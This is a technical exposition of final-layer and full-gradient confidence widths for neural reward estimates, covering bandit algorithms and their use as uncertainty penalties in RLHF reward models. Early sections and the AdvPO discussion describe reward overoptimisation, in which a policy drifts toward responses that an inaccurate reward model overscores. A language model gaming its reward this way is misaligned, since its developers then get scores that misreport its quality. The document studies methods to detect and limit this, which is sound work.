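# Final-Layer and Full-Gradient Confidence Bounds for Neural Reward Estimates

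## Reward estimates, confidence widths and the choice of features

A reward estimate is a prediction of how good an action will turn out to be. In advertising, the action might be placing an ad and the reward a click. In language model training, the action is a whole response to a prompt, and the estimate comes from a reward model, a network that learns to score how good a response is, usually from people's comparisons of responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

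A confidence bound puts an error bar on each estimate, and the true reward lies inside the bar with a stated probability. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary reward model, which outputs one score per response, provides no measure of uncertainty. One way to get an error bar with little computation is to treat the network as a linear model in some set of features, because statisticians already know how to compute error bars for linear models. The choice of features affects both the size of the error bar and the computation it requires.

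### Adding the error bar and subtracting it

A learned reward is inaccurate for some responses, and a policy (the language model under training) optimised for high scores tends to end up producing those responses. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels, and optimised a policy against the smaller model. On both a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, the smaller model's score kept rising after the larger model's score had started to fall, an effect called overoptimisation. Training makes the problem worse because the policy drifts towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026)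 points out that, without a measure of uncertainty, training then treats every score as equally trustworthy.

Subtracting the error bar from the estimate gives a cautious lower bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this to best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N responses and returns one, by choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. Adding the error bar gives an upper bound, which favours responses that have rarely been tried. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, writes both bounds as $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. It lists published uses on both sides: penalising or filtering uncertain responses, exploration bonuses, and choosing which comparisons to send to annotators.

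For Gaussian uncertainty with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious reward of $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$ and an optimistic one of $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the weight on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Because this correction uses the variance, a response with ten times the uncertainty loses a hundred times as much reward. Under $r - \beta u$ it loses only ten times as much, so a constant tuned for one formula won't work in the other.

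Most of the theory about adding the bar comes from the contextual bandit, a repeated task in which a learner sees a context, picks one action and observes only that action's reward. It never finds out what the other actions would have paid. Regret is the reward lost by the learner's choices compared with the best available ones. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, define it over $T$ rounds as

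$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{t,a_t^*}-r_{t,a_t}\big)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken and $a_t^*$ the action with the highest expected reward. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds the error bar to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total. Thompson sampling explores through randomness instead: it draws one plausible set of weights from a probability distribution and takes the action that looks best under that draw.

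If the error bars are valid, a UCB learner's regret in any round is at most twice the error bar of the action it chose. The chosen action's total (estimated reward plus error bar) is at least as high as the best action's total, which is at least the best action's true reward. The chosen action's true reward is at most two error bars below its own total. Low regret therefore requires error bars that are valid and that shrink as data come in.

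### The width from ridge regression

Suppose the reward is linear in a feature vector $v$, so that each observed reward is $r_i = v_i^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon_i$, with unknown weights $\theta^*$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. The solution is

$$\hat\theta = M^{-1}\sum_i v_i r_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top .$$

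$M$ is the design matrix. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, get from here to an error bar in two steps. Substituting the expression for $r_i$ splits the error in the weights into a part due to noise and a part due to the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero:

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = M^{-1}\sum_i v_i\varepsilon_i \;-\; \lambda M^{-1}\theta^* .$$

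Then they multiply by the feature vector $v$ of a new input and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|v^\top\hat\theta - v^\top\theta^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{v^\top M^{-1}v}\;\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_i v_i\varepsilon_i\big\|_{M^{-1}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\theta^*\|\Big),$$

where $\|u\|_{M^{-1}}$ means $\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}$. The square root in front is the width. It is the only part that depends on the new input, and it is large when the input's features are unlike those in the data. The bracket is the same for every input. An upper limit on it is the confidence radius, the number that turns a width into an error bar in units of reward.

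The noise term is random, so the radius needs a probability statement. For noise with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$, and weights of length at most $S$, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following radius is large enough in every round:

$$R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(M)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

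(The exponent on $\det(\lambda I)$ has the wrong sign in their main theorem, but the right one in the derivation before it and the corollary after it.) The textbook confidence region for least squares does not apply here, because a bandit learner chooses its next input after seeing earlier rewards. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that this region stops being valid once the inputs are no longer fixed in advance.

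A small example shows how the pieces behave. Take two features and $\lambda = 1$. The data contain 100 observations with $v = (1,0)$ and none with any component along $(0,1)$. The design matrix is then diagonal with entries 101 and 1, and the widths are

$$\sqrt{1/101}\approx 0.10 \ \text{ for } (1,0), \qquad \sqrt{1/1} = 1.0 \ \text{ for } (0,1).$$

With $R = 0.5$, $S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 2.6, so the error bars are 0.26 for the first action and 2.6 for the second. If the first action's 100 rewards averaged 0.8, ridge regression estimates about 0.79 for that action and exactly 0 for the second, which has no data. A UCB learner compares the upper bounds, 1.05 and 2.6, and tries the second action. A cautious learner stays with the first because its lower bound is 0.53, compared with −2.6 for the second. One observation of the second action would cut its width from 1.0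 to 0.71.

In a direction with no data the width is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the second width to 3.2 and barely changes the first. A smaller $\lambda$ also shrinks the $\sqrt{\lambda}S$ term in the radius, so there is a trade-off. Because $M$ is computed without the rewards, the width measures how well the inputs cover a direction, not how well a linear model describes the reward.

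The radius is also loose. In the example, the weights have length at most 1, so the second action's true reward can't be further than 1 from the estimate of 0, yet the bar is 2.6. Practitioners often drop the formula and tune a constant instead. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, describe the multiplier in LinUCB, the standard linear UCB algorithm, as a tuning parameter that controls how much the learner explores. With a tuned multiplier, only the relative size of the widths still comes from the theory.

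Those widths shrink in the way UCB requires. Each time the learner takes an action with a large width, $M$ grows in the direction of that action's features, which reduces the width. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the squared widths of the actions taken, each capped at 1, have a sum that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. Regret then grows as $d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features, up to logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling also depends on these widths. In the linear case it draws weights from a Gaussian with covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$, so the spread of its predictions is proportional to the width.

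### Rewards learned from comparisons

Ridge regression assumes that someone observes a reward for each action. Human annotators of language-model responses usually give no number. They see two responses to a prompt and say which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to a reward: the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

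Training a reward model means choosing the weights that make the annotators' choices most probable. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the rewards.

This changes the design matrix, because each comparison is an observation about $v(x,y) - v(x,y')$, and $M$ must use the outer products of these differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound of the same form as the ridge bound for rewards that are linear in fixed features. They average the outer products over the $n$ comparisons, whereas ridge regression sums them, so their $\lambda$ corresponds to $n\lambda$ in $M$. Their radius also contains a factor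 $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at the largest reward the model class allows. The slope is about 0.20 at 1 and 0.045 at 3. When one response is far better than the other, annotators nearly always agree, so another vote adds little information about the size of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature. With 100 such comparisons and $\lambda = 1$ in the summed matrix, the width of the difference is 0.10, while the width of the first response alone is 1.0. The larger width doesn't matter if the goal is only to decide which of the two responses is better. To avoid it, they subtract a reference vector from all features before computing widths. As a rule of thumb, they use the most common feature vector in the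 data as the reference.

Some published methods don't take the difference between the two responses' features. The matrix that Zhang and colleagues use for their error bar sums the outer products of each response's features separately, as if the annotator had scored each one. In the same example, this reduces the width of the first response from 1.0 to 0.10. But a new response with features $(3,1)$ differs from the first by $(2,0)$, a direction about which the comparisons contain no information. The summed matrix gives this difference a width of only 0.20, compared with 2.0 for the difference-based matrix. How much this matters on real data depends on how often responses differ in directions that the comparisons missed.

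When rewards are learned from comparisons, there is more reason to subtract the confidence width from the estimate than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action bandit in which the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound gives a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This bandit is a worst case built for the proof, and ordinary preference data may look nothing like it. For exploration, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare the two responses whose feature difference has the largest confidence width.

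### Two candidates for the feature vector

All of this took $v$ as given. A neural network offers two natural candidates, and a network with one hidden layer is enough to define both:

$$f(x) = w^\top\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),$$

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The first candidate is $\phi(x)$, the output of the last hidden layer. The second is $g(x)$, the gradient of the output with respect to every weight in the network, $w$ and $W$ together:

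$$g(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \partial f/\partial w \\ \partial f/\partial W \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \phi(x) \\ w_1\,\mathbf{1}[W_1x>0]\;x \\ \vdots \\ w_m\,\mathbf{1}[W_mx>0]\;x \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $W_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when hidden unit $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. The top block of $g(x)$ is $\phi(x)$ itself. The same holds in any deeper network whose output layer is linear, language-model reward models included. (Zhang and colleagues write $e(x,y)$ for the last-layer features and use $\phi$ for the output weights, which is easy to trip over.)

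For example, suppose the two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and let $w = (0.5, -1)$. The input $(1,2)$ has $\phi = (3,0)$ and $g = (3, 0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0)$. The input $(0,3)$ also has $\phi = (3,0)$, but its gradient is $g = (3, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0)$. A width computed from $\phi$ is therefore the same for both inputs whatever the data, while one computed from $g$ can differ.

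With $W$ held fixed, $f$ is exactly linear in $w$, and $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector. If all the weights may move, $f$ is only approximately linear, by a first-order Taylor expansion around the current weights, and $g(x)$ is the feature vector. Using $\phi(x)$ therefore leaves out uncertainty in $W$, while using $g(x)$ covers every weight but relies on an approximation. Zhu and colleagues use $\phi$ in their theory and hold it fixed for simplicity, though they concede in a footnote that real reward-model training can change it as well.

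The final-layer width, used by neural-linear methods, puts $\phi(x)$ into the formula, with a design matrix written $A$. The full-gradient width uses $g(x)$ instead, with a design matrix written $Z$, and its best-known use is in the NeuralUCB algorithm of Zhou and colleagues. With comparison data, both widths use the difference between two responses' vectors in place of a single vector. $Z$ is much larger than $A$, which was the main reason Xu and colleagues gave for using only the last layer. A 7-billion-parameter reward model has a last hidden layer of about four thousand outputs, so $A$ has some 17 million entries and an ordinary computer can invert it in seconds, while $Z$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

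## Computing a width from the final layer

A final-layer width takes a trained network, one pass over its training data and some routine linear algebra. The steps are:

1. Train the network on rewards or comparisons in the usual way.
2. Run every training input through the trained network and save $\phi(x)$, the vector that the output layer multiplies. If the output layer has a bias term, append a constant 1.
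3. Build $A = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ and invert it.
4. Solve for the last-layer weights, $\hat\theta = A^{-1}\sum_i \phi(x_i) r_i$.
5. For a new input, compute $\phi(x)$ and the width $\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x)}$.
6. Multiply the width by a confidence radius, taken from a formula or tuned.

Solving for the weights again matters because the ridge bound applies to the ridge solution, and the network's existing output weights can be quite different if training stopped early.

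The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying $\phi(x)$ by ten and dividing the output weights by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the same $\lambda$ then has a hundredth of its former effect. So before reusing a value from another network, one has to compare the sizes of the two networks' feature vectors.

### NeuralLinear and Neural-LinUCB

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, combined this procedure with Thompson sampling and called the result NeuralLinear. Their network has two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action. All actions share the features $\phi(x)$, but each has its own $A$, its own weights and its own noise variance $\sigma^2$. The variance gets an inverse-gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers with parameters $a$ and $b$ and mean $b/(a-1)$. After $n$ observations of an action,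 the parameters are

$$a_n = a_0 + \frac{n}{2}, \qquad b_n = b_0 + \frac12\Big(\sum_i r_i^2 - \hat\theta^\top A\,\hat\theta\Big).$$

The bracket equals the smallest penalised squared error that any last-layer weights can achieve. The estimated noise therefore rises when a linear function of the features fits the rewards poorly. The width doesn't depend on this fit, because $A$ contains no rewards.

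In each round, the algorithm draws a $\sigma^2$ for every action, then draws weights $\theta$ from a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\sigma^2A^{-1}$. It takes the action with the highest $\theta^\top\phi(x)$. For a given $\sigma$, the predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the width, so $\sigma$ multiplies the width just as the confidence radius does.

Suppose an action has 100 observations at $\phi = (1,0)$, of which 80 had reward 1 and 20 had reward 0. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a_0 = b_0 = 3$, the mean of $\sigma^2$ is about 0.22, so $\sigma$ is about 0.47. The spread is then 0.05 for another context with $\phi = (1,0)$ and 0.47 for one with $\phi = (0,1)$. The theoretical radius for this design matrix was 2.6, more than five times $\sigma$.

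With few observations, the prior determines how much the learner explores. Riquelme and colleagues started from $a_0 = b_0 = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, then tuned the settings on two datasets. The resulting priors had an expected noise variance of 2.7 for one dataset and 0.027 for the other.

Xu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound instead of random draws. Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, chooses the action with the highest $\hat\theta^\top\phi(x) + \alpha_t\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x)}$. Each action has its own input vector, so all actions can share one $A$. The algorithm updates $A$ and $\hat\theta$ every round but retrains the network only every $H$ rounds, with $H = 100$ in the experiments.

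Their theory sets the radius to

$$\alpha_t = \nu\sqrt{2\Big(d\log\big(1 + t\log(HK)/\lambda\big) + \log(1/\delta)\Big)} + \sqrt\lambda\,M$$

for noise level $\nu$, $d$ features, $K$ actions and weights of length at most $M$. With nine features, seven actions, $\nu = 0.5$, $\lambda = M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 8.3 after 15,000 rounds. In their experiments Xu and colleagues used 0.02, roughly 400 times less, so the theory's probability guarantee no longer applies.

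### When the representation changes

Both algorithms keep retraining the network, and retraining can change what each entry of $\phi(x)$ represents. For example, after 100 observations with $\phi = (1,0)$, $A$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 1. If the two hidden units and their output weights then swap during retraining, the network's predictions stay the same, but the 100 inputs now have $\phi = (0,1)$. Under the old $A$, their width rises from 0.10 to 1.0, while an untried input whose features are now $(1,0)$ gets a width of 0.10. Real retraining mixes features less neatly, but it can also make widths too large or too small, and widths that are too small are the dangerous error for a cautious learner.

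NeuralLinear avoids the problem by passing all the data through the network again after every network update and rebuilding $A$. Riquelme and colleagues warn that this may require too many resources in practice. The learner has to store everything it has seen, and the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Neural-LinUCB computes each outer product in $A$ using the network's features from that round and never updates it. The justification is that training barely moves the weights of a very wide network, so $\phi(x)$ barely changes. The lemma behind this requires a width of at least $H^{18}$, which is $10^{36}$ for $H = 100$, but the networks in the experiments had a width of 2,000.

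Two details of the training probably help more than the lemma. Each retraining starts from the same initial weights. The loss also evaluates the new features with the output weights that were in use when each observation came in, so a swap like the one above would increase the loss.

In *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) tested whether features stay fixed during training. They trained networks with 50 to 1,024 hidden units and tracked the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of two inputs' gradients $g(x)$, for a fixed pair of inputs. The kernel changed less in wider networks, but it still changed during a significant part of training. This evidence about $\phi(x)$ is indirect because $\phi(x)$ is only one block of the gradient.

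Their own method is for learners that can't store all their data. It keeps 100 observations per action. For each stored input $j$ it computes the old width $s_j$ from the old features and the old matrix. Then it looks for a new inverse matrix $B$ that gives the same widths with the new features $\phi_j$:

$$\min_{B \succeq 0}\; \sum_j \big(\phi_j^\top B\,\phi_j - s_j^2\big)^2 .$$

The constraint $B \succeq 0$ rules out negative squared widths. The algorithm takes gradient steps on this sum and corrects any negative eigenvalues after each step. It uses the network's current output layer as the starting guess for the weights. Nabati and colleagues call this procedure likelihood matching. An earlier version, *Deep Neural Linear Bandits* (2019), did the matching once per learning phase, while the 2021 version does it at every step.

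With 50 features, $B$ has 1,275 free entries, but matching on 100 stored inputs gives only 100 equations, which leaves most of $B$ undetermined. The undetermined part carries over from the previous matrix, even though the coordinates may have changed meaning. The published pseudocode also adds the stored observations to the matrix again after matching. The matched widths already reflect those observations, so counting them twice probably shrinks the widths faster than the data justify.

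It still works well. Nabati and colleagues tested four treatments of $A$ on 11 datasets, with 10 runs each, and scaled the rewards so that a random policy scores 0 and the best method on each dataset scores 1.

| What happens to $A$ when the features change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recompute it from all data (NeuralLinear) | 0.914 |
| Keep the old outer products | 0.832 |
| Match the old widths on stored data | 0.917 |
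| Rebuild it from stored data alone | 0.588 |

Keeping stale features hurt performance far less than discarding data. About half of the gap between 0.832 and 0.917 comes from a single dataset, Scania Trucks. The top row isn't strictly comparable with the others because that version retrained every 400 rounds, while the others retrained every round. Nabati and colleagues also tried carrying over the output weights without the matrix, but this scored 0.572, no better than rebuilding from scratch, so the learner needed to preserve the matrix.

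On one dataset, Statlog, a learner that rebuilt $A$ from its small store every 400 rounds had a peak in regret after each retraining, because it resumed exploring actions it had already found to be poor. The learner with stale features started slowly and did well later. Either pattern in a live system is a reason to check $A$.

A more direct check is to compute the widths of the training inputs. If $A$ is up to date, each width is below 1, because $A$ includes that input's own outer product, and the squared widths add up to less than the number of features. In the swap example there are two features and the squared widths add up to 100, so $A$ must be stale. A total below the number of features doesn't show that $A$ is up to date.

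Reward models for language models are an easier case because developers usually train them once and freeze them, then can build $A$ from the final features. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has about 170,000 comparisons, this requires running about 340,000 responses through the network. The problem returns if developers later retrain the reward model on new comparisons but keep using the saved inverse.

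### Sum and difference matrices

With comparison data there are two versions of $A$: the sum matrix that Zhang and colleagues use in AdvPO, their method for training a policy cautiously, and the difference matrix from the theory of Zhu and colleagues. With $\phi_c$ for the chosen response and $\phi_r$ for the rejected one, they are

$$A_{\text{sum}} = \lambda I + \sum\big(\phi_c\phi_c^\top + \phi_r\phi_r^\top\big), \qquad A_{\text{diff}} = \lambda I + \sum(\phi_c-\phi_r)(\phi_c-\phi_r)^\top .$$

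In the earlier example of 100 comparisons between $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, with $\lambda = 1$, this gives

$$A_{\text{sum}} = \begin{pmatrix} 201 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{diff}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 101 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The response $(1,0)$, much like $(1,1)$, gets a width of about 0.10 from $A_{\text{sum}}$ and 1.0 from $A_{\text{diff}}$. In the direction $(0,1)$, where the annotators did provide information, $A_{\text{sum}}$ gives the larger width, 0.14 compared with 0.10 from $A_{\text{diff}}$.

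The reason is an identity:

$$\phi_c\phi_c^\top + \phi_r\phi_r^\top = \tfrac12(\phi_c-\phi_r)(\phi_c-\phi_r)^\top + \tfrac12(\phi_c+\phi_r)(\phi_c+\phi_r)^\top .$$

$A_{\text{sum}}$ includes the information from each comparison at half weight and, at the same weight, information about $\phi_c+\phi_r$ that an annotator's choice doesn't reveal. A width from $A_{\text{sum}}$ is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the width from $A_{\text{diff}}$, but it can be arbitrarily smaller.

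The two matrices are nearly equal if the features of the chosen and rejected responses average zero and are unrelated to each other, because the cross terms $\phi_c\phi_r^\top$ then cancel over the dataset. I don't expect embeddings to behave like this, since both responses follow the same prompt.

The disagreement is harmless along any feature that the prompt alone determines, because subtracting one response's vector from the other's cancels that feature. It matters when a feature had the same value for both responses in every training pair but the policy can change it. Suppose the data contain English prompts with two English responses and French prompts with two French responses. $A_{\text{sum}}$ then has plenty of data on the language feature, so it gives a small width to a policy that starts answering English prompts in French, although no annotator compared a French answer with an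 English one. $A_{\text{diff}}$ has no data in that direction and gives a large width.

$A_{\text{diff}}$ can give even a familiar response a large width, as with $(1,0)$ above, so it should be used to compute the width of a difference between two responses, such as the policy's response and a reference response to the same prompt.

AdvPO does take a difference of feature vectors, but it uses the other matrix, $A_{\text{sum}}$. Its penalty is $b\sqrt{g^\top A_{\text{sum}}^{-1}g}$, where $b$ is the confidence radius and $g$, in this formula only, is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in $g$. The switch from English to French doesn't cancel, but $A_{\text{sum}}$ makes its penalty small.

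Averaging before computing the width also lets opposite shifts cancel out. If the policy answers as many French prompts in English as English prompts in French, the language entry of $g$ is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each response. They consider this an advantage because too much pessimism can stop the policy from improving.

### The theorem behind AdvPO

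Zhang and colleagues support their width with a theorem. If the network is infinitely wide and the matrix of NTK values on the data is positive definite, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; b\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top A_{\text{sum}}^{-1}\,\phi(x,y)} + \text{const},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the estimate. The proof first splits the true reward, using a lemma from Xu and colleagues:

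$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y) + \theta_0^\top\,\nabla_W\phi(x,y;W_0)\,(W^*-W_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $W_0$ are the initial output and hidden-layer weights, and $\theta^*$ and $W^*$ are the ideal ones. The term with $W^*$ is the part of the reward that the last layer misses, and the proof replaces it with a constant upper bound. The proof then uses a 2017 result by Li, Lu and Zhou on generalised linear bandits to bound the error in the output weights, $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{A_{\text{sum}}} \le b$, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to get the width.

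Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them. However, the constant is only an upper limit on a term that depends on the gradient at $(x,y)$, and the proof does not rule out that this term is largest for unfamiliar responses.

Infinite width doesn't remove it either. In the lemmas of Xu and colleagues, the bound on $\|W^*-W_0\|$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ for a network of width $m$, while the bound on the gradient grows as $\sqrt m$, so the bound on their product stays constant as $m$ grows.

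The bound on the output weights has a more basic problem. In the example's 100 comparisons, adding $c$ to the first output weight raises both responses' rewards by $c$, so the old and new weights fit any amount of such data equally well. Measured with $A_{\text{sum}}$, the two sets of weights are $c\sqrt{201}$ apart, or about $14c$, but the inequality in the proof would make this distance zero.

The error arises because Li, Lu and Zhou's result is for actions with one observed outcome each, whereas a comparison yields one outcome for two responses. The distance measured with $A_{\text{diff}}$ is only $c\sqrt\lambda$, which can be bounded by limiting the length of the weights. Zhu and colleagues' bound relies on this, so for fixed features there is a valid proof for the difference matrix but not for the sum matrix.

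The proof also assumes that $\hat\theta$ minimises the training loss. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which generally isn't the minimiser. Refitting the output weights on the frozen features would fix this and take little compute. Zhang and colleagues tuned $b$, setting $b^2$ to 1, 5, 10 or 15, to find a value at which the policy's uncertainty levelled off late in training and its validation reward was highest.

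AdvPO's width has better experimental support than theoretical support. In the overoptimisation experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the width increased on both datasets as the smaller reward model's scores moved away from the larger one's. On the summarisation data, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models didn't rise steadily with that gap. Some of the correlation between the width and the gap may only reflect training time, since both tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point.

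### Memory and computation

With 4,096 features, $A$ has 16.8 million entries, which take up about 67 MB in 32-bit numbers. Nabati and colleagues remark that linear methods have numerical problems beyond roughly 1,000 features, so 64-bit numbers are safer, and they take up 134 MB. The one-time inversion of $A$ takes on the order of $7\times10^{10}$ operations. After that, computing each width takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with about 7 billion for a 7-billion-parameter reward model to process a single token. NeuralLinear needs a separate matrix for every action, but a reward model needs only one, because the response is part of its input.

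## Computing a width from the full gradient

The full-gradient width uses the same linear algebra as the final-layer width, but it is harder to justify because a network's output is not linear in its hidden-layer weights. NeuralUCB, the contextual bandit algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, uses the full-gradient width.

### NeuralUCB line by line

The network has $L$ layers with $m$ units in each hidden layer, and its output is multiplied by $\sqrt m$. This factor makes the squared length of $g(x)$ grow in proportion to $m$, so the algorithm divides by $m$ wherever it multiplies two gradients. Before the first round, the algorithm draws random initial weights $\theta_0$ and sets $Z = \lambda I$. The initial network consists of two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so it predicts 0 for every input.

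Each round has six steps:

1. For every action $a$, compute the prediction $f(x_a;\theta)$ and the gradient $g(x_a;\theta)$ at the current weights.
2. Give each action the score
$$U_a = f(x_a;\theta) + \gamma\sqrt{g(x_a;\theta)^\top Z^{-1} g(x_a;\theta)/m},$$
where $\gamma$ is the confidence radius.
3. Take the action with the highest score and observe its reward.
4. Add $g(x_a;\theta)\,g(x_a;\theta)^\top/m$ for that action to $Z$.
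5. Go back to $\theta_0$ and retrain by gradient descent on all the data so far, using the loss
$$\tfrac12\sum_i \big(f(x_i;\theta)-r_i\big)^2 + \tfrac{m\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$
6. Recompute $\gamma$.

The penalty in step 5 pulls the weights towards their initial values, not towards zero. To see why, replace the network by its linearisation at $\theta_0$. The initial prediction is 0, so $f(x;\theta) \approx g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$. With $u = \sqrt m\,(\theta-\theta_0)$, the loss becomes

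$$\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\,g(x_i;\theta_0)^\top u - r_i\Big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2 ,$$

which is ridge regression with features $g/\sqrt m$ and design matrix $Z$. The $\lambda$ in $Z$ and the $\lambda$ in the training loss are therefore the same number. If someone trains a network without this penalty and picks a $\lambda$ for $Z$ afterwards, the width no longer belongs to the estimate it is supposed to describe.

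For a very large network trained for long enough, the radius in step 6 is the one Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved for linear models, with $Z$ as the design matrix, $\nu$ as the noise level and $S$ as the upper bound on the length of the ideal $u$. For a finite network, Zhou and colleagues add correction terms that shrink roughly as $m^{-1/6}$, so making them ten times smaller requires about a million times as many hidden units. These terms also contain unspecified constants, so nobody can compute the exact radius for a real network.

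Step 4 uses the gradient from before the retraining, and the algorithm never updates the earlier outer products. $Z$ can therefore become outdated in the same way as the matrix $A$ in Neural-LinUCB. Restarting from $\theta_0$ each time probably limits the drift. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) uses a safer method in its bandit experiments, rebuilding the uncertainty estimate regularly, by default after every gradient step.

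### Frozen gradients and sampled rewards

NeuralUCB₀, a variant in the appendix of the same paper, computes every gradient at $\theta_0$ and never trains the network. Its features are fixed random functions of the input, and its estimate is the exact ridge solution. The gradients in $Z$ therefore never become outdated, and the radius needs no correction terms, but the learner can't improve its features. Zhou and colleagues expected NeuralUCB to do better in practice, and in their experiments it did.

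Their theory doesn't explain this advantage. The proof for NeuralUCB works by showing that, with enough hidden units, the trained weights end up close to the ridge solution on frozen gradients, which is what NeuralUCB₀ computes. If training made a clear difference, the networks in the experiments were probably too small for the proof to apply.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, kept the trained network but replaced the upper bound with a random draw. For each action their algorithm, NeuralTS, computes

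$$\sigma_a^2 = \lambda\, g(x_a;\theta)^\top Z^{-1} g(x_a;\theta)/m$$

and draws a reward from a Gaussian with mean $f(x_a;\theta)$ and standard deviation $\nu\sigma_a$, where $\nu$ is now a setting that controls exploration. It takes the action with the highest draw.

NeuralLinear draws a weight vector, which takes little computation for a last layer but a lot when the vector has an entry for every weight in the network. NeuralTS avoids that computation by drawing each action's reward directly, but this discards the correlations between actions. If two actions have identical gradients, a draw of weights would raise or lower both predictions together, whereas NeuralTS draws the two rewards independently. With many near-duplicate actions, the highest draw will tend to be an overestimate.

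The extra $\lambda$ in $\sigma_a^2$ is easy to miss when copying settings from one algorithm to the other. In a direction with no data, NeuralUCB's width is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, while $\sigma_a$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The two algorithms have the same spread when $\gamma = \nu\sqrt\lambda$. Zhang, Li and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ down to 0.001, where $\nu$ has to be about 32 times $\gamma$ to give the same spread.

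### Why a linear bound can hold for a network

Suppose the environment fixes all the inputs in advance: $K$ actions in each of $T$ rounds, so $TK$ inputs in total. Write $h(x_i)$ for the true expected reward of input $x_i$, and look for weights $\theta^*$ that satisfy

$$g(x_i;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0) = h(x_i) \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,TK.$$

This is a system of $TK$ linear equations with one unknown per weight. If the gradients are linearly independent, it has a solution for any rewards.

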